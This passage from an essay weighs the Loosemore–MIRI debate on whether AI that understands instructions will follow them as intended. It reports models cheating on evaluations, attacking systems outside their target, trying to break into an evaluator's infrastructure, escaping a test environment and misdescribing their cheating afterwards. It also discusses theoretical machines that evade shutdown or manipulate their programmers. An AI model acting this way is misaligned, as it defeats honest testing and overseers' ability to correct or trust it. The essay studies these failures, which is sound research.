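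Developers can punish what reality doesn't, which is why the diploma robot is a serious objection. While they can still switch the machine off, their regret may have serious consequences for it. But a machine that understands them will also understand when it needs to behave. A comment under Bensinger's post described a machine whose trainers reward it by pressing a button. This works well until the machine is clever enough to outwit them. It then has a motive to claim that the training has made it moral, and later it turns all available matter into reward-button circuitry. Loosemore's argument works against a machine that blunders openly from the start, but not against one that behaves well for as long as it could be punished for behaving badly.

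### Reward hacking in current models

In 2013 nobody could test these arguments on a machine that understood ordinary instructions. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, people began asking whether MIRI's writers should revise their views, since the model followed directions and kept within moral limits pretty well. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that human values had turned out to be easier to specify than MIRI expected, which is a separate question from whether a model cares about them. He stressed that he was not accusing MIRI of having thought that AIs wouldn't understand those values.

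Language models resemble the machine Loosemore's defender had in mind, because they take instructions in words and interpret them with the same network that plans their actions. But they still engage in reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test or training measure without doing the task people intended.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its tests of hacking skill, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated environment without breaking certain rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model analysed sometimes tried to cheat, unprompted. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the evaluation software for the answer. One model, whose task was impossible because of a configuration error, ran code on an outside service to try to get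 into AISI's infrastructure and set off a security alert.

When AISI asked the models what they had done, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they called it wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, which AISI thought might sometimes be a genuine misunderstanding. Those cases would fit Loosemore's 2012 account, in which the machine misinterprets the instruction. In other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then went ahead. This is close to what Bensinger described. However, written reasoning is an incomplete guide to why a model acts, and models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

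Testers can make misunderstanding less likely by telling a model plainly what they want. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. With the ordinary instructions, 37.1 percent of all passes involved cheating. He then told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, and in the strictest version he listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The propensity to cheat fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and in four the instructions increased cheating.

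The models cheated much less when the instructions were clearer, which gives Loosemore some support. But the threat of failure changed the incentives as well as the information, so a model that cared only about passing would also have reason to stop. The remaining cheating is hard to blame on misunderstanding, since Kouremetis had spelled out what he didn't want.

Cheating rates also differ widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, and gives a rate of 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists others: 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7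 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These figures are evidence against Loosemore's claim about power, at least at present levels of ability. A model that cheats in half its runs can still be capable enough for a company to sell. AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable, and thought that training methods had a large effect. Developers therefore seem to have to train models to do what people meant, and Astra's low rate suggests that they can do so with some success.

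The results refute the idea that any system able to understand an instruction will carry it out as intended, but they fall far short of demonstrating a Maverick Nanny. A model that cheats on a test may have picked up a habit of taking shortcuts, with no lasting goal behind it. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers Gray Swan's results, and its headline places the larger problems in higher-stakes settings. Some evidence supports this. InternetUA describes Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. It also describes OpenAI agents that escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Neither case shows whether a superintelligence would have a fixed goal, or whether its developers would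 notice a bad one in time.

Also in July 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, proposed measuring the gap between what a reasonable person would take a user's request to mean and what an AI agent does in response. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted King Midas's wish, reads a request too literally and might buy a coffee plantation when its user wanted a cup of coffee. A "golem" genie does the right thing but does harm in the process, for example by hacking an airline to book a flight. The tests would include tasks that no one can complete honestly. The scoring would weight each failure by the harm it would cause, and would also have to account for usefulness, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by refusing to do anything.

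The Nanny would do terribly on such a test, but its score would not settle the argument between Loosemore and Bensinger. An agent that buys a coffee plantation may have misunderstood the request, or it may have understood and bought the plantation anyway. To find out which, testers would also have to ask the agent, before it acted, what the user wanted, and then compare its answer with what it did.

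## Can a machine be built to check its goals against its makers' intentions?

Loosemore proposed to guard against a badly worded goal with checking code that compares the AI's plans with its programmers' stated intentions. Yudkowsky had considered the same idea in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). He called it "an extremely good idea", but warned that the check could fail in the same way as the goal. If the code tells the machine to maximise its programmers' satisfaction, rewiring their brains might satisfy them more than any change to the code would. An instruction to "Do What I Mean" has the same problem, because somebody has to program that too and may get it wrong.

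Loosemore asked why a machine that is supposed to consult its programmers would rewire them before asking. In his own retelling, though, the machine does ask first. The programmers say no, and it plans to rewire them so that they will say yes next time. He suspected Yudkowsky of assuming that a more efficient route to an objective excuses the machine from every other constraint.

Yudkowsky's example doesn't need that assumption, because the check in it produces a score that the machine tries to maximise. Suppose an honest revision of the code would bring the programmers' satisfaction to 80 points out of 100. Rewiring the programmers has a 95 percent chance of bringing it to 100, and scores zero if it fails. Rewiring averages 95 points, so the machine chooses it.

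But a check can also be a condition, such as "carry out no plan that the programmers, as they are now, have not approved". Rewiring the programmers is a plan, so the machine would have to ask them first, and they would refuse. Loosemore was right that Yudkowsky's example doesn't apply to this kind of check. Someone must still define "plan", "approved" and "as they are now" in code, though. A machine with the goal of tiling the galaxy with smileys could describe the project in flattering terms, or influence the programmers in ways the code doesn't count as a plan. The condition blocks rewiring, but how many subtler tricks it blocks depends on how well it is written.

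Loosemore defended the check again in a 2013 exchange on LessWrong. He imagined an AI whose goal is a class of results, X, which it describes to its programmers in words. They agree that its goal code matches the description. Later, the code recommends an action that violates every feature of X. Loosemore wanted the machine to compare each proposed action with the verbal description and shut the goal code down for adjustment if they conflicted.

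A commenter replied that the machine's goal had always been some other goal, Z, rather than X, and that the machine had lied about Z, simplified it, or not yet been clever enough to describe it. The commenter argued that a machine with goal Z would look for a way around a fail-safe that blocked Z. Loosemore answered that the check was part of X, not a fail-safe, so the machine "WANTS to check" as much as it wants anything else. The commenter agreed that such a machine would behave well, but said the whole difficulty was giving it goal X in the first place.

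Another participant doubted that the comparison would work even then, because deciding which inconsistencies matter takes human judgement. A strict test would shut the machine down whenever it tried something new, and a looser one would miss some disasters. The machine might also conclude that its goal code defines what the description means, so nothing the code recommends could be inconsistent with the description.

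Loosemore fairly complained that the stories begin with engineers who have done their best to make the machine friendly, so it is a bait-and-switch to then say they might leave out an obvious fix. This answers anyone who says the engineers would forget the check, but it doesn't answer the commenter, who supposes that they include it and get it wrong.

### The seed AI

Bensinger's 2013 essay set out three ways to make a machine friendly. Programmers could teach it to grasp what instructions mean and then tell it to satisfy their preferences. They could program it to work out human preferences without relying on language. Or they could work out those preferences themselves and program them into the machine.

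Loosemore's proposal is closest to the first, and Bensinger doubted that it was the easy option. Meaning might be "ten thousand heterogeneous problems" with no common solution. It might also be harder than ethics, because language evolved recently and could be more of a kludge than our values are. Understanding what people say may already require a good understanding of what they want, in which case starting with language saves no work. And a machine that understands a command can still carry it out in a terrible way, because "do what you're told" leaves a lot unspecified.

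Bensinger's main argument was that a superintelligence could easily tell us what code we should have written, but we have to write the seed AI before the superintelligence exists. The seed is the first, limited program, which people expect to improve itself into a superintelligence. He considered instructing the seed to discard its original values and become friendly once it understands friendliness. But programmers would have to give it some criteria for recognising friendliness, and if one of them was slightly off, the seed would improve itself towards the wrong thing.

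A critic in the comments replied that engineers have to solve language anyway, because a machine that can't hold a conversation isn't an AGI. The critic argued that the machine would then need only two goals, to understand English and to obey the directive "be friendly", and that its makers could test its understanding as they went along. Bensinger answered that an AGI, like an intelligent alien, need not know much about humans.

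The timing argument is logically valid, but it relied on a forecast that machines would understand language only when they were nearly too powerful to correct. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised someone else's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". According to *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Bensinger later said that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. The critic was right about the order of events, since engineers now have systems that understand English well and that they can still retrain. A machine can therefore help them write the criteria for friendliness.

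### Treating the goal as evidence

The computer scientist Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley developed a mathematical version of the idea that a machine should doubt its goal. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a robot that is meant to maximise value for a human but doesn't assume that it can measure that value perfectly. If the human reaches for the off switch, the robot treats this as evidence that its plan was bad, which it would not conclude if lightning switched it off.

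The robot can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action and let the human decide. Let *U* be the action's unknown value to the human. If she knows *U* and approves only good actions, then

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the value the robot expects if it lets its owner decide, and the right side is the highest value it can expect if it decides alone. In Russell's example, a robot could book an expensive hotel for its owner. The robot's estimate of the booking's value to her ranges from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, she has a 60 percent chance of approving, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

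This result depends on how good the owner's judgement is and how uncertain the robot is. Suppose she gives the wrong answer one time in ten. Asking is then worth 15.4, which is still more than 10. But if the robot has learned enough about her to be sure that the booking is worth between 5 and 25, acting at once is worth 15 and asking only 13.5. The robot then expects to serve her better by ignoring the switch. The same can happen if the owner never makes mistakes but doesn't know something that the robot knows.

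Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied similar reasoning to written goals in 2017, under the name inverse reward design. The robot treats its reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. Suppose an engineer who was thinking of grass and dirt writes a reward for crossing terrain, and the robot then comes across lava. A literal robot would walk through the lava if that route were shorter. A robot using inverse reward design infers that the reward is weak evidence of what the designer would want near lava, and if it plans cautiously, it goes around. A Nanny built this way would notice that its programmers hadn't considered compulsory dopamine when they wrote "make people happy".

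This is the closest the technical literature comes to the machine Loosemore thought any sane designer would build. It has a standard against which its stated goal can be wrong, and it treats protests as evidence against that goal. MIRI replied with an objection known as "fully updated deference". A machine that defers to people because it is uncertain has a reason to reduce its uncertainty by studying them. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. It can predict this, and may avoid being switched off now so that it can later act on what it has learned.

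That would be harmless if the machine ended up with the right answer. But people have to write the rule it uses to infer their wishes from their behaviour, and they can get that rule wrong. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI, supposedly built to optimise human preferences, that plans to tile the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is unsure which colour that is and might well ask, but it is already sure about making paperclips, so the answer wouldn't stop it.

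Defenders of the Berkeley approach can fairly say that this shows a need for a better learning rule, and that uncertainty is still useful. An uncertain robot is safer than a certain one while it is still learning. But people want an off switch mainly as insurance against getting the rule wrong, and in that case the robot's uncertainty may not protect them. Code that checks the goal has the same weakness, because it can correct the goal only by a standard that someone has already installed.

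### Training on written principles

In 2022 the AI company Anthropic introduced a training method, Constitutional AI, that looks much more like Loosemore's proposal. A language model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle written in plain English, and rewrites it. Engineers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model uses the same principles to choose the better answer from each pair, and its choices supply the reward for further training.

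A later commenter on Bensinger's essay cited this in Loosemore's favour, writing that using an AI's understanding of ethics to change its motives is so "unghostly" that "it's actually been done". The commenter added that this doesn't prove much, because one part of a program correcting another was never an appeal to the supernatural. The commenter is right up to a point. Yudkowsky had ridiculed the idea of a machine that reads its code and kindly reinterprets it, but here a machine's interpretation of its makers' words does affect what it later does.

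The method doesn't remove the older difficulty, though. It rewards answers that a model judges to fit the principles, so it is closer to the check that rewards approval than to the one that forbids acting without consent. It also shapes the model during training but doesn't force the finished model to consult the principles before it acts.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, addresses the possibility that training has gone wrong. It explains the reasons for most of its instructions, and it tells Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its own broader ethical judgement, because training might leave Claude with mistaken values that it can't detect. The constitution thus answers the problem of fully updated deference with a written instruction to accept correction even when Claude feels sure. Whether Claude follows that instruction depends on the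 same training that may have gone wrong.

In practice such training works fairly well, but not completely. Claude models still cheated in Gray Swan's tests, though relatively rarely. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* identifies misaligned personas, in which a model takes on a bad character, as the main problem so far with the motives that training produces. It gives less weight to the danger that a model trained purely to predict text will become an agent with its own aims, and lowers its estimate of that danger from 5–10 percent to 1–5 percent. In the MIRI stories, someone had specified a single fixed goal badly. Misaligned personas are a different kind of failure, which a better-worded goal might not prevent.

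### The argument over GPT-4

Barnett argued in 2023 that human values had proved easier to specify than MIRI expected. The argument depends on separating three things that people often confuse: a machine understanding human values, caring about them, and giving people a usable function for rating how good any outcome is. An AI that only understood human values might lie or stay silent, so its understanding would not give people such a function.

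Barnett argued that MIRI had expected the function to be hard to get, and he had good evidence. Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares showed Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom flooding a room because its instructions left out most of what Mickey cared about, and called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. GPT-4 would not flood the room, and people could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's.

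Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He argued that the hidden complexity of human wishes mattered because someone has to get all of it into the machine's *preferences*, which is a different and harder job than getting it into the machine's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Barnett objected, correctly, that he had explicitly disclaimed the view Yudkowsky was refuting.

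Bensinger conceded less about language than Barnett wanted. He called the early arrival of language ability an update to "some of our models of AI", but did not say that alignment now looked easy. Soares made the most useful objection, which was that the hard part is finding concepts that remain good when something far more powerful than a person optimises for them, and that sensible answers to ethical dilemmas don't provide such concepts. An ordinary person can say that Alice, who is in labour, needs an ambulance if the car has a flat tyre, but Soares didn't think that person's raw judgements were fit to connect to a superintelligence either.

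Another participant pointed out that a program could also "dial a random phone number" and ask whoever answered what was good, and nobody thinks that solves alignment. The best response was that a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the situation, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision and have access to all of that system's information.

Barnett had the stronger argument about history. Stories in which a machine takes an English instruction absurdly literally describe current models badly. He repeated this point a year later and admitted that careless wording had helped people misread him. Soares was more convincing about maximisers. If engineers used GPT-4's verdicts as a utility function, a powerful optimiser would search for whatever GPT-4 rates most highly, including things it rates highly by mistake, as the smile classifier might have done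 with tiny smileys. VojtaKovarik, another commenter, summarised the remaining disagreement well. Current models do care about our preferences to some extent, and the question is whether powerful ones will do so *robustly*, without competing aims and under much more optimisation pressure.

Barnett also noticed that Bensinger's genie exactly follows the utility function its makers gave it, which helps Loosemore's case. A later critic replied that the argument therefore assumes a hand-coded utility function and doesn't apply to language models, so the genie *might* not care. Loosemore had complained all along that his opponents treated one family of designs as the whole of AI.

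### Are today's networks swarm relaxation systems?

Loosemore wrote that swarm relaxation had more in common with connectionist systems, the forerunners of today's neural networks, than with Canonical Logical AI. Modern language models share several features with swarm relaxation. Their units mostly have no clear meaning, and a concept such as "cat" is spread across many of them. Each output depends on an enormous number of small influences, and the others can outweigh any one of them. A model doesn't normally calculate a utility for each possible action, and its goal isn't written anywhere in its code.

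Standard language models lack the relaxation in Loosemore's design, where the atoms keep adjusting to one another until they settle. A language model produces each piece of text by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, then stops whether or not anything has settled. Some researchers have found that the model gradually refines its prediction from layer to layer, which is a little like settling, but later layers can't send anything back to earlier ones within a pass. The model's units are also very simple, while Loosemore wanted atoms with active machinery of their own.

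The most important difference for safety is in training. Loosemore expected motives to emerge from many constraints that check one another. Developers now give models much of their final character by rewarding them with a numerical score, which can be badly chosen just as a utility function can. The finished model may have no explicit goal, but training has still pushed all of its weights towards whatever scored well.

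This undermines Loosemore's main reason for trusting such systems. He told a critic in 2015 that a swarm relaxation AI would go badly wrong only if most of the relevant constraints, probably thousands, failed independently at once. If ten safeguards each fail a tenth of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases when their failures are unrelated, but could do so one time in ten when they share a cause. The critic thought shared failures were likely, because people disagree about ethics and intelligent people have reached appalling conclusions while weighing many considerations. Loosemore replied that this misunderstood weak constraints. He compared them to the thousands of clues that let us recognise a scene, where we notice at once if a single clue clashes strongly with the rest.

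That comparison works when the clues come from a world independent of the viewer. But a trained network's constraints all come from the same training process, so rewarding it for passing a test by any means can weaken many of its constraints against cheating at once. Reward hacking in current models suggests that this happens. Networks that have no goal statement to misread, and that interpret what people mean well, have still learned to get reward by cheating.
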